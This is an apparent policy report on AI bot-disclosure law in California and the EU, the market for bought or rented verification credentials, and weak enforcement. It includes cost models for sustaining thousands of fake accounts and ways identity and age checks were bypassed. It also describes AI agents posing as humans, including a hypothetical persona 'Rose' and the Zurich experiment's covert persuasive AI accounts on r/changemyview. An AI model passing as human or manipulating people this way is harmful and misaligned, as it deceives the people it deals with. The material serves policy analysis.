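5. The user does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The third and fourth conditions describe separate deceptions. An undisclosed bot that recommends a fertiliser and describes it accurately misleads readers about who is speaking, but arguably not about the content of the message. Under the law's wording, the bot's user may have done nothing illegal. A prosecutor would also have to prove the user's intent, which is harder than proving that a label was missing.

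SB 1001 makes disclosure a defence rather than a strict requirement. A person who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the law, provided the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

The definition of a bot is hard to apply to modern agents. If an operator types five words and an agent writes a thousand-word post, lawyers could argue over whether the post is "the result of a person". If Dana writes half the posts on an account and her agent writes the other half, the account probably falls outside the definition.

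SB 1001 also places no duty on the service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet providers, so a social network does not have to look for hidden bots or label those it finds. The law sets no penalty either.

### What AB 410 would have changed

Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025 to replace the test of intent with a plain duty. An early version imposed the duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, worried that the wording of the definitions might imply that an AI could be a person, and Wilson agreed to make clear that the people behind the bots would be liable. The April version differed from SB 1001 in most of the ways that matter for impersonation:

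| | SB 1001 | AB 410, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deception aimed at a sale or a vote | Any purpose |
| Bot | Account whose posts are substantially all not the result of a person | Account or application whose posts are substantially all the output of generative AI, and which a reasonable person could believe is human |
| Opening notice | A defence | Required when the bot first communicates with someone |
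| Later questions | No rule | The bot must answer truthfully and not try to mislead |
| Platforms | Express exemption | Exemption repealed |
| Penalty | None stated | $1,000 per violation, or a court order to stop |

If the exemption had been repealed, the duty to disclose a bot would still have fallen on whoever used it, so platforms would not have been responsible for finding other people's bots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interpreted the repeal as requiring platforms to disclose the bots they ran themselves.

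The bill did not define what counted as one violation. If an agent hid its nature from 500 forum members, its user might have owed $500,000 if a court counted each member as a separate violation, or $1,000 if it counted the whole deception as one. Only government lawyers, such as the Attorney General or a district attorney, could have brought the case.

AB 410 would also have covered only bots that communicate "autonomously". Wilson accepted that limit to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The bill did not specify how much oversight was enough, so an operator who skimmed each post and clicked "approve" might have claimed the exemption.

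The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0 in July. The Senate's appropriations committee held it on 29 August, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action. The legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, according to the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The bill therefore appears to have died in committee, leaving SB 1001 unchanged.

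Cost may have been one reason the bill was held. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Bots* (2025) warned that new lawsuits could bring significant costs for the courts, at about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. But the analysis predates that decision, so it cannot establish the reason for it.

California has passed rules for particular kinds of chatbot. SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that users must be told the software is not human. Unlike AB 410, SB 243 lets users sue. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains that users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Large businesses in the state will also have to disclose their AI chatbots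 from 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). Both laws appear aimed at companies talking to their own customers, so they are unlikely to help Dana if a private person's agent joins her forum.

### The EU's four conditions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, regardless of motive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, interpret the rule in detail but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

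Even the guidelines' formal adoption took time. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. In November, the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered 23 language versions and described the guidelines as adopted, but gave no adoption date.

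Article 50(1) applies when four conditions are met. The software must be an AI system, which excludes ordinary out-of-office replies and messages that follow fixed rules. Its purpose must include interaction, meaning it can take in what a person says or does and respond. One exchange is enough, even if the AI starts it. The interaction must be direct, and the other party must be human, so background traffic between two programs does not count.

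The requirement that the interaction be direct matters most for a forum. If Dana asks a chatbot to draft a reply and posts it herself, the other members are not interacting directly with the AI, and Article 50(1) does not apply. A company is not exempt merely because an employee could have stepped in. Under the guidelines, the exemption requires a human to have properly reviewed the AI's output and sent it as the main person in the conversation. This test is stricter than the one in AB 410, which leaves "oversight" undefined.

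The European Commission lists coding agents and bots on social networks among the systems covered. An account that only reposts other people's messages may not be covered, because it has no two-way exchange with its readers. Such accounts can still make an opinion look more popular than it is.

### When the AI is "obvious"

A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI. Obviousness is judged from the perspective of the "average consumer" in EU consumer law, someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The provider works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then decides whether an average member of that audience would recognise it as AI.

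The European Commission wants the exception limited to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" that people are dealing with AI. General knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one when they encounter it. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if every player can tell what they are. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if customers might think a person wrote its replies. A provider could hardly ever rely on the exception on an open forum, where children and people unfamiliar with AI may be reading.

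The Act also lets an AI system pose as a person in a criminal investigation if the law authorises it and protects other people's rights. It excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one.

Where the duty applies, providers must notify people by the start of their first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty, and neither does a watermark that only software can read. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. It also wants providers to avoid showing so many notices that people stop reading them.

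Besides requiring the notice, the guidelines say providers must design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that a person is confused. Meta's chef bot would fail this test despite the line under its picture.

### Agents and the people they act for

An ordinary chatbot stays on one company's website, where the company can display a banner identifying it as a bot, but an agent might open an account on a forum its maker has never heard of. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet people should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not specify what counts as architecture, but a line that any user can delete from a settings file seems a weak way to comply.

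The Commission also writes that agents have to reveal that they are artificial and identify the person they are acting for, so that it is clear who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the results. The law firm William Fry reads the passage the same way in its summary, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). California's bot law and AB 410 don't require bots to identify the person they act for. Under either system, Shambaugh would have learned something new only from that requirement, since the agent that attacked him had already disclosed that it was software.

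The legal basis for requiring bots to name their principal is less secure than the basis for requiring an AI label. The Commission's summary of Article 50(1) mentions only a duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to disclose the principal appears in the non-binding guidelines, so a provider could argue in court that the Act does not require it.

This part of the guidelines also weakens the claim that disclosure keeps people anonymous. If Dana sends an agent to the forum with a label reading "AI agent", she keeps her pseudonym. If the label included her legal name, she would lose the anonymity she could have had by posting the same words herself. The Commission does not explain whether a pseudonym or an account name would be enough.

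Without proof, an agent could also name the wrong person. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold signed statements of an agent's identity and permissions. These would work much like the delegation token Dana's forum could issue, but they would introduce the identity checks that a simple disclosure law avoids.

### Who is bound by Article 50(1)

The duty falls on providers, meaning any person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. Providers outside the EU are also covered if people use the system's output in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. A company that modifies somebody else's system, for instance by training it on new data, and releases the result under its own name becomes the provider of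 a new system.

A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, must label deepfakes. It must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50(1) does not require a deployer to make its chatbot announce itself, because the provider should already have built that in.

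The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Other laws may still apply to that person, who would lose the exemption by earning regular income from the activity. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content do not count as deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to.

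A company that breaks the AI Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €30,000. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities will do most of the enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, but a person who mistakes a hidden bot for a human has no reason to complain.

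### A hobbyist's agent in Dana's forum

Suppose Leo, a software hobbyist, downloads a free open-source agent. He connects it to a company's AI model and gives it the persona of Rose, a retired teacher with a large garden. The agent joins Dana's forum under that name, gives advice about greenfly and makes friends. Leo earns nothing from it, seldom reads the posts and tells nobody that Rose is software.

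If Leo and the forum are in California, he has probably met three of SB 1001's five conditions: he uses a bot, it communicates with Californians, and he intends to mislead them about what it is. But the law doesn't require him to disclose the bot, because he isn't selling anything or trying to influence an election. If he started earning commission on a plant food and had Rose make false claims about it, he could violate SB 1001 unless he labelled the account as a bot. AB 410 would have required the label from the first greeting, regardless of his motives.

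If Leo and the forum are in France, his own position is uncertain. As a private user he has no deployer duties, and even a deployer would not owe this particular notice. The duty to disclose most likely falls on whoever publishes the agent software. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so the publisher of a complete open-source agent has to build in disclosure.

The publisher might reply that its software is not a complete AI system, since it does nothing until someone connects a model. The European Commission exempts open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. The company that supplied the model could point out that Article 50 covers AI systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. If both arguments succeed, neither company has to give the forum a notice.

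Leo might then be the provider himself, because he put the pieces together and set the agent running. The exemption for private use covers the duties of deployers, not providers. But the guidelines' examples of building or modifying systems involve companies and other organisations, and they do not settle whether connecting two downloads and writing a personality file counts as developing an AI system. It is also unclear whether Leo has put the system into service "under his own name", since forum members see only the name Rose.

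| Who | SB 1001 | AB 410, if it had passed | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | No duty, unless he deceives people for a sale or a vote | Would have had to ensure disclosure and truthful answers | None as a user; possibly bound as a provider |
| Publisher of the agent software | No duty unless it uses the bot itself | No duty unless it uses the bot itself | Bound if the software is an AI system; not if it is only a component |
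| Supplier of the model | No duty unless it uses the bot itself | No duty unless it uses the bot itself | Not bound for the model alone |
| Dana's forum | Exempt as a platform | Bound only for bots it runs | Not bound for carrying the posts |

Even a publisher that accepts its duty cannot guarantee that the agent will identify itself, because Leo has the source code and can delete the part that makes it do so. The publisher is responsible only for the system as released, so it could comply with the law while Rose still passes as a retired teacher. A closed product that runs on a company's own servers is much easier to regulate, because the company controls both the notice and the agent.

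Dana's forum could fill the gap with its own rule, requiring a label on every automated account and banning those that lack one. It would not need to prove what Leo intended or decide who counts as a provider. But if banned, Leo would lose only his account, and he could open another.

### The compelled-speech objection

A California law that reached Leo would have to cover bots that sell nothing and seek no votes. That raises a problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this objection to AB 410 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised. EFF argued that requiring all chatbots to identify themselves, and not just malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant public interest and is unconstitutional.

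EFF argues that some chatbots deliver "the speech of natural persons processed through a computer program", as when a company writes answers to common questions in advance and the program picks one. People also write the code of more sophisticated chatbots. If a bot's words are a person's speech, making the bot open with a government-required notice changes what that person says. The notice would also spoil, in the first line, an artist's work that depends on the audience wondering whether a character is real.

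SB 1001 is less vulnerable to this objection because it is narrow. It applies only when someone intends to deceive others to make a sale or influence a vote, and a state has a clear interest in preventing that. Even so, the committee's own 2018 analysis of SB 1001 raised significant First Amendment concerns. AB 410 removed the intent and purpose limits, which would have extended the law to cover Leo but also made it easier to challenge.

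The committee replied in 2025 that generative AI has weakened the link between a program's output and any human's message. A developer who trains a model on vast amounts of text does not choose its sentences and often cannot predict them, unlike a programmer who writes a bot's fixed answers. The committee cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's actions and people's right to free speech. Her comment came in a separate opinion in a case about how social networks moderate posts, so it offers the committee some support but does not decide the question for chatbots.

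The committee also argues that disclosure is a mild form of regulation. AB 410 would have let a bot discuss any subject and take any side, as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. A federal appeals court wrote in 2018 that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech, and that such requirements are "routinely upheld". The committee believes the public has an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human wherever they could reasonably be mistaken.

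That reply works better for some bots than for others. The committee quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who accept that AI output may convey a person's ideas when that person has carefully shaped it to reflect their views. The committee concedes that courts would have to look at individual cases and that AB 410 might sometimes have affected a human's free speech. An activist who spends weeks teaching a bot to argue exactly as she does has a stronger free speech claim than Leo, who wrote one personality file and rarely looks at the results.

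Leo would also find it awkward to make both of his arguments. To resist the label, he would want to show that Rose's posts are his own speech. But if Rose falsely accused a nursery of selling diseased plants, he would prefer to say that the agent wrote the accusation by itself.

The committee's defence covers a label that reads "bot", but not one that names the person behind the bot, which the European Commission wants for agents. An American version of that rule would have to overcome a further objection, because it would take away the anonymity of people who may have good reason for it, such as an employee using an agent to criticise her employer.

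## Whether credentials can be bought, rented or faked

A disclosure law relies on operators to label their bots, which operators who want to deceive people won't do. A check at sign-up should work on dishonest operators too, because anyone who wants to pose as 10,000 people has to pass it 10,000 times or pay others to do so. Its strength therefore depends partly on how much it costs to pass. The best price data are for the codes that platforms send by text message, one of the weakest checks in common use.

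### The price of a text message

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. This should connect each account to a real phone, but vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a University of Cambridge paper in Science, tracked the vendors' prices daily from July 2024 to July 2025 across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

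Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, who led the work, identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and built a price index from several of the ten largest. The index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. If one vendor has 900 at 10 cents and another has 100 at $1, the weighted average is 19 cents, while a simple average of the two prices would be 55 cents. The result is closer to what a bulk buyer would pay than to what someone might pay for a single code.

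University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for one verification:

| Platform, worldwide | Price | Country, all platforms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | UK | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | US | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

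"The costs are absolutely trivial," Roozenbeek says in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). But when his team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer has to pay for failures too, a 10-cent verification costs an average of 48 cents per success with the first provider and about 11 cents with the second.

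Much of that difference comes from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms recognise and block many of them. A physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. Fake accounts also cost more where SIM cards cost more. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and rules that require photo ID.

Those rules make a Japanese verification about 50 times as expensive as a British one, but they protect Japanese users of Facebook much less than the price difference suggests. An operator can post about Japan from an account registered in Russia, and few readers will notice where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy an account with a local number. The team examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found average rises of 15% on WhatsApp and 12%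 on Telegram, but no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook or Instagram. The researchers think that influence campaigns drove the rises, which is consistent with the prices, but the buyers can't be identified from price data.

Ready-made accounts cost more than verifications. *Problems*, published by not.bot, a company that sells its own proof of personhood, cites a 2025 study of 38,253 social media accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces. The median asking price was $157, presumably because many accounts came with followers or a record of posts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a cheaper seller, who asked $2.10 to $40 for accounts on 11 platforms, including PayPal. It also lists merchants who claim to sell verified accounts with the payment company Stripe. These are advertisements, and some sellers may be cheating their customers.

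### World IDs for sale

An iris scan should be much harder to buy in bulk, because each person can enrol only one pair of eyes. But reports of a market in World's credentials go back to 2023, when the company was called Worldcoin. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* repeated a claim by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. BlockBeats did not say whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had enrolled with them. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans, but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

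The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs and tokens for cash. If so, the orb scanned real people, and neither the scan nor the cryptography could have revealed anything wrong.

In the latest allegation, reported by Basu (2026) on 28 April in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, the crypto investigator ZachXBT described a black market for verified accounts. According to CoinGape, a screenshot showed them on sale for as little as $0.50 on escrow platforms, which hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The screenshot doesn't show how many accounts were sold or whether they still worked afterwards. If the price is roughly right, an iris-verified account costs about five times as much as a phone verification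 for X, and half as much as one for WhatsApp.

A price that low is plausible where people have little use for the credential. World has given tokens to people who enrol, so someone could sign up for the tokens and then sell the credential for extra money. The tokens have also attracted organised fraud. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes one such group in Berlin.

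DiResta expects "mule" accounts to emerge, whose owners sell or rent access for limited periods to people trying to get around fraud controls in banking and telecoms. She gives no figures for how common such rentals are or what they cost. A delivery company would have the same problem if a courier passed its identity check and then rented out the login. Checking the courier's documents again would not help, because the name on the account would be real. The company would need to know who was using the account that day.

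World tries to verify that the person on a Zoom call is the one who enrolled for the World ID. According to Proof of Talk, the system compares a signed image from enrolment, a live selfie and the video that other participants see. Someone who bought a World ID would fail this check unless the original owner was available for the call or the buyer could forge the owner's face.

### Humanity Protocol's nine million IDs

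Humanity Protocol, a rival to World, identifies people by their palms. In June 2025, DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets* quoted a leaked conversation in which the founder, Terence Kwok, said that nine million Human IDs existed and that "quite a lot" were bots. He said the company had verified close to one million people. At the time, its website advertised more than six million Human IDs.

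DL News first reported that 88% of Humanity Protocol's users were bots, then corrected this because an unverified user is not necessarily a bot. In its review of 2024, Humanity Protocol describes reserving an ID as a first step, before any palm scan. Most of the nine million IDs were therefore closer to reservations than credentials, and some must have belonged to people who never finished verification.

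Operators had a reason to reserve IDs in bulk, because the company planned to give away 1.2 billion tokens. However, users had to scan a palm to collect the tokens, so the scan may have worked as intended by preventing millions of unverified IDs from collecting them. Kwok's figures show that a company's headline total can be a poor guide to how many humans it has checked, but they don't show how many of the million verified IDs belonged to different people. Proof of Talk found no independently audited user count for any proof-of-personhood system it reviewed, including World, which claimed nearly 18 million verified people in April 2026.

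A year later, Humanity Protocol lost control of some of its signing keys. The Block's *Wallets linked to Humanity Protocol drained for over $32 million* (2026) reported the losses in June. Humanity Protocol said the thief also used stolen keys to create about 100 million new tokens. The reported thefts involved tokens rather than Human IDs, but a stolen key for signing personhood credentials would be as damaging as a forged signature.

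### Forged faces and stolen licences

Many identity checks ask for a photograph of a document and a selfie. To pass as somebody else, a fraudster needs that person's document and a convincing version of their face. Stolen documents are plentiful. Torpey (2026), in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*, mentions 153 million driving licences that went on sale after a breach at an identity-verification company. A limit of one account per licence would do little to stop a buyer, because each licence belongs to a different person. The main remaining obstacle would be producing a convincing face to match each licence.

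The US identity rules described earlier require liveness detection to let through fewer than 7% of impostor attempts. If a product only just meets that limit and each deepfake attempt costs an assumed 50 cents, a fraudster would need about 14 attempts, or about $7, for each success. A limit on retries would raise the cost, but a forgery method that fools the software once may fool it nearly every time, which would lower the cost towards 50 cents. The real cost could be well outside this range because the 7% is a ceiling set for products, not a measurement of how often current deepfakes succeed.

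Some identity checks fail without any forgery. Torpey describes an attack in late July 2026 on nearly 500 American users of Polymarket, a betting site. Someone who tried to open a new account with an existing customer's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, reportedly gained access to that customer's account and the bank accounts and debit cards linked to it. A source told the Wall Street Journal that this was an engineering problem. In effect, the site accepted knowledge of a person's details as proof of being that person.

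### The EU's age-verification app

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, declared the EU's age-verification app "technically ready" on 15 April 2026. The app is meant to let people prove they are old enough for a website without revealing who they are. King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026) reports that researchers found vulnerabilities within hours. Security consultant Paul Moore bypassed the app that month, and TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* reports that he did so again in July, after the Commission had improved its security.

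In one of Moore's two bypasses, a website received a passing result although nobody had shown the app a document. In the other, the website received a genuine proof for a visitor whose age the app had never checked. In August, EFF reported that the app had repeatedly accepted the same "over-18" token and that the zero-knowledge features worked only in a closed demonstration version. The failures are therefore evidence about the app and its design, not about the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs.

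People can also get around the check without technical skill. Olivier Blazy, a cryptographer on a French task force on digital identity, told POLITICO, in a report that longform.social reposted, that a nephew could take his phone, unlock the app and use it to pass as over 18. When TechRadar asked about circumvention, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission also relies on parents and the app aims to keep children from seeing unsuitable content unintentionally, an aim that does not cover teenagers who seek it out.

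Moore concludes that "anonymous age verification doesn't work", because a trustworthy answer about someone's age has to be tied to their identity. His concern about lending is reasonable, since a website that receives only "over 18" may not detect that one adult has vouched for 500 children.

Personhood credentials limit this kind of lending, because 500 strangers using Dana's credential would all appear on the gardening forum under the same pseudonym. But a way to skip the document check would do far more damage to a personhood system than to an age check, because it could let one operator pose as any number of people, while each teenager needs only one proof of age.

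### What it costs to keep 10,000 accounts running

Entry prices alone understate the cost of a long campaign, because platforms ban accounts and the operator has to replace them. A better measure is the cost of keeping one account active for one day:

cost per account-day = price of a pass ÷ expected days before a ban

Suppose an operator wants to keep 10,000 accounts running on one platform for a year, and each lasts ten days on average. If a phone verification costs 10 cents, each account costs 1 cent a day. The first 10,000 cost $1,000, and replacing them every ten days brings the total for the year to $36,500.

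Now suppose the platform requires a personhood credential and the operator rents 10,000 for the year. There is no reliable rental price, so the table uses both the 50 cents in ZachXBT's screenshot and an arbitrary $20. If the platform bans only the account, the operator can open another with the same credential at no extra cost. If it bans the person who holds the credential, the operator has to rent from someone else.

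| Check | What a ban removes | Cost on day one | Cost for the year | People required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code, $0.10 | The account and number | $1,000 | $36,500 | None |
| Credential, $0.50 | The account | $5,000 | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| Credential, $20 | The account | $200,000 | $200,000 | 10,000 |
| Credential, $0.50 | The person | $5,000 | $182,500 | 365,000 |
| Credential, $20 | The person | $200,000 | $7.3 million | 365,000 |

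The ten-day lifetime and both rental prices are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out labour, AI costs and failed verifications, and it assumes that prices stay the same however many credentials the operator rents.

With 50-cent credentials and bans that remove only the account, the operator would pay less over the year than for today's text messages. Raising the price 40-fold, to $20, would increase the total to $200,000. If the price stayed at 50 cents but bans applied to the person, the total would be almost as high, at $182,500. The operator would then also have to recruit 365,000 people, about 2% of everyone World says it has verified, and the price would probably rise long before it had recruited them all.

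Faster detection also raises an operator's costs if bans follow the person. If the platform found each fake account after one day instead of ten, an operator paying 50 cents per credential would need 3.65 million people and $1.8 million a year. If bans removed only accounts, the operator would still need just 10,000 people and $5,000, however quickly the platform found the accounts.

Slow detection has the opposite effect. In 2019 the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought comments, likes, views and followers on 105 posts, and found that four in five were still online four weeks later. If accounts disappeared at that rate, and the daily risk of removal stayed constant, the average account would last about 125 days. Phone verifications for the whole campaign would then cost about $2,900 a year, and an operator facing bans on people would need about 29,000 people instead of 365,000.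 The test is old, and it measured how long the purchased engagement stayed online rather than how long the accounts lasted.

An operator can also spread the cost of a credential across many sites. Dek says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular apps and profit from the rest. Personhood credentials could work the same way, because services cannot connect one person's pseudonyms. A $20 credential used at 100 services costs 20 cents per service, and a ban at one does not affect the other 99.

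Brezun (2026), a draft specification from Tools for Humanity, would help a single service enforce bans. A website would see one identifier for the same verified human "across all of their accounts, devices, and agents", within a scope that the website declares. The website could ban that identifier, which would also exclude the person's agents. But the identifier belongs to whoever enrolled. If that person had rented out their credential, they would be the one banned, and they would lose nothing if they had never planned to use the site. The operator who rented the credential would move on to another.

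Repeated face checks would make renting more expensive. If the platform checked the enrolled person's face once a week, and each owner charged 50 cents to appear, the appearances alone would cost $260,000 a year for 10,000 accounts. The 50-cent fee is another assumption, and an operator who could forge the faces would avoid most of the expense.

### Which attackers a higher price stops

DiResta defends personhood credentials without requiring that they be impossible to sell. She argues that no system is free of fraud, and that trying to build one would lead to surveillance and constant demands for proof. She thinks the goal should be "reasonable friction in the right places". A check can therefore be worth having even if every credential can be bought, as long as large-scale deception costs more than it earns.

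That should stop a lot of commercial manipulation, where margins are thin. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 comments, or 5 cents each. An account that posts 20 comments before a ban brings in about €1. The seller can pay 10 or even 50 cents for the account and still make money, but would lose money at $20. The same applies to fake reviews and repeated free trials, as long as each account earns little.

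Political campaigns don't have to make a profit, and many need far fewer than 10,000 accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. With $20 credentials, ten-day lifetimes and bans that follow the person, a network of that size would cost about $830,000 a year and require nearly 42,000 people. A small group could hardly afford that. A government or a rich donor could, but would find it harder to recruit so many people without anyone revealing the scheme.

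A state might not need to recruit anybody. Dek says state actors are hard to see in the market for fake accounts because they often use their own infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some of the work. A government that issues personhood credentials could also issue them to people who don't exist. Services could refuse that government's credentials, but that would also shut out its real citizens.

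Price also matters little to a fraudster who needs only one convincing account. Thousands of dollars for a credential would have been a negligible expense for the criminals who took $25.5 million from Arup. The owner of a single AI agent such as MJ Rathbun wouldn't need to buy a credential, because one honest enrolment would be enough.

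## Whether hidden bots are found and punished

The owner of a single agent can pass a check honestly and then let the agent post as a person. A disclosure duty is aimed at that kind of silence, but it deters only operators who expect to be caught and to pay for it. Roughly:

expected penalty = chance that someone detects the bot × chance that the authorities then identify and fine its operator × size of the fine

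Suppose platforms detect 60% of hidden bots and the authorities fine the operators of 1% of those. With the $1,000 penalty that California considered in AB 410, an operator would lose $6 on average. These percentages are assumptions, but real cases give some idea of how large each one is.

### California's law after seven years

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019, and DiResta found no reported case of anyone enforcing it. A warning letter or quiet settlement might not be made public, and a private lawsuit could cite the law to support another claim without counting as enforcement. But her search should have found any announced prosecution or published judgment.

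The law's design is a likelier reason for the lack of recorded enforcement than widespread compliance. The law requires proof of intent, states no penalty and relies on disclosure by the operator, who has the most reason to hide the bot. AB 410 would have fixed some of these problems, but it did not pass.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried acting against Rytr, a supplier of text for fake reviews, instead of the people posting them. Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 kinds of output, including reviews and testimonials. A subscriber entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the software wrote a review, often adding specific details the subscriber had not supplied. According to documents in the Federal Register (2024), 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews.

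In December 2024 the FTC approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. The FTC then set the order aside by two votes to none, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December.

The FTC accepts that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the FTC has applied this principle: the company supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is deceptive by nature, or it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone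 had published any of the drafts. Ferguson had argued that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn pencil makers.

Policy also played a part, because the FTC was reviewing old orders under President Trump's AI Action Plan and found that this one unduly burdened innovation. The legal objection is still serious. A volume of 10,000 reviews looks suspicious, since hardly anyone has an honest use for that many, but the FTC had not traced any of them to a shop's website.

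People who post fake reviews can still be liable. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reports that the FTC also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and interprets the dismissal and the letters as a shift from policing AI tools to policing conduct. That shift makes detection more important, because an agency that pursues conduct has to find heavy users one by one, whereas the order against Rytr cut off all of its heavy users at once.

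### Four months of Article 50

The EU's disclosure duty, Article 50 of the AI Act, is too new to have a comparable enforcement record. It had applied for four months by 5 December 2026. The European Commission's Q&A on the duty explains who can impose fines but reports no investigations or fines.

Companies got no extra time to comply with the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for adding machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market.

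The EU's AI Office handles enforcement for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. If Dana complained about Leo's bot Rose, her national authority would probably first have to work out who the provider was.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

One of the best-documented cases of hidden AI accounts took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed bots and AI-generated content.

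From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies there. According to its draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the first, AI models received only the post. In the second, they also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 replies to each post, used an AI judge to choose one through a knockout tournament, and posted it about 15 minutes later. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

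The draft reports these results:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on the community's style | 9% | 5–14% |
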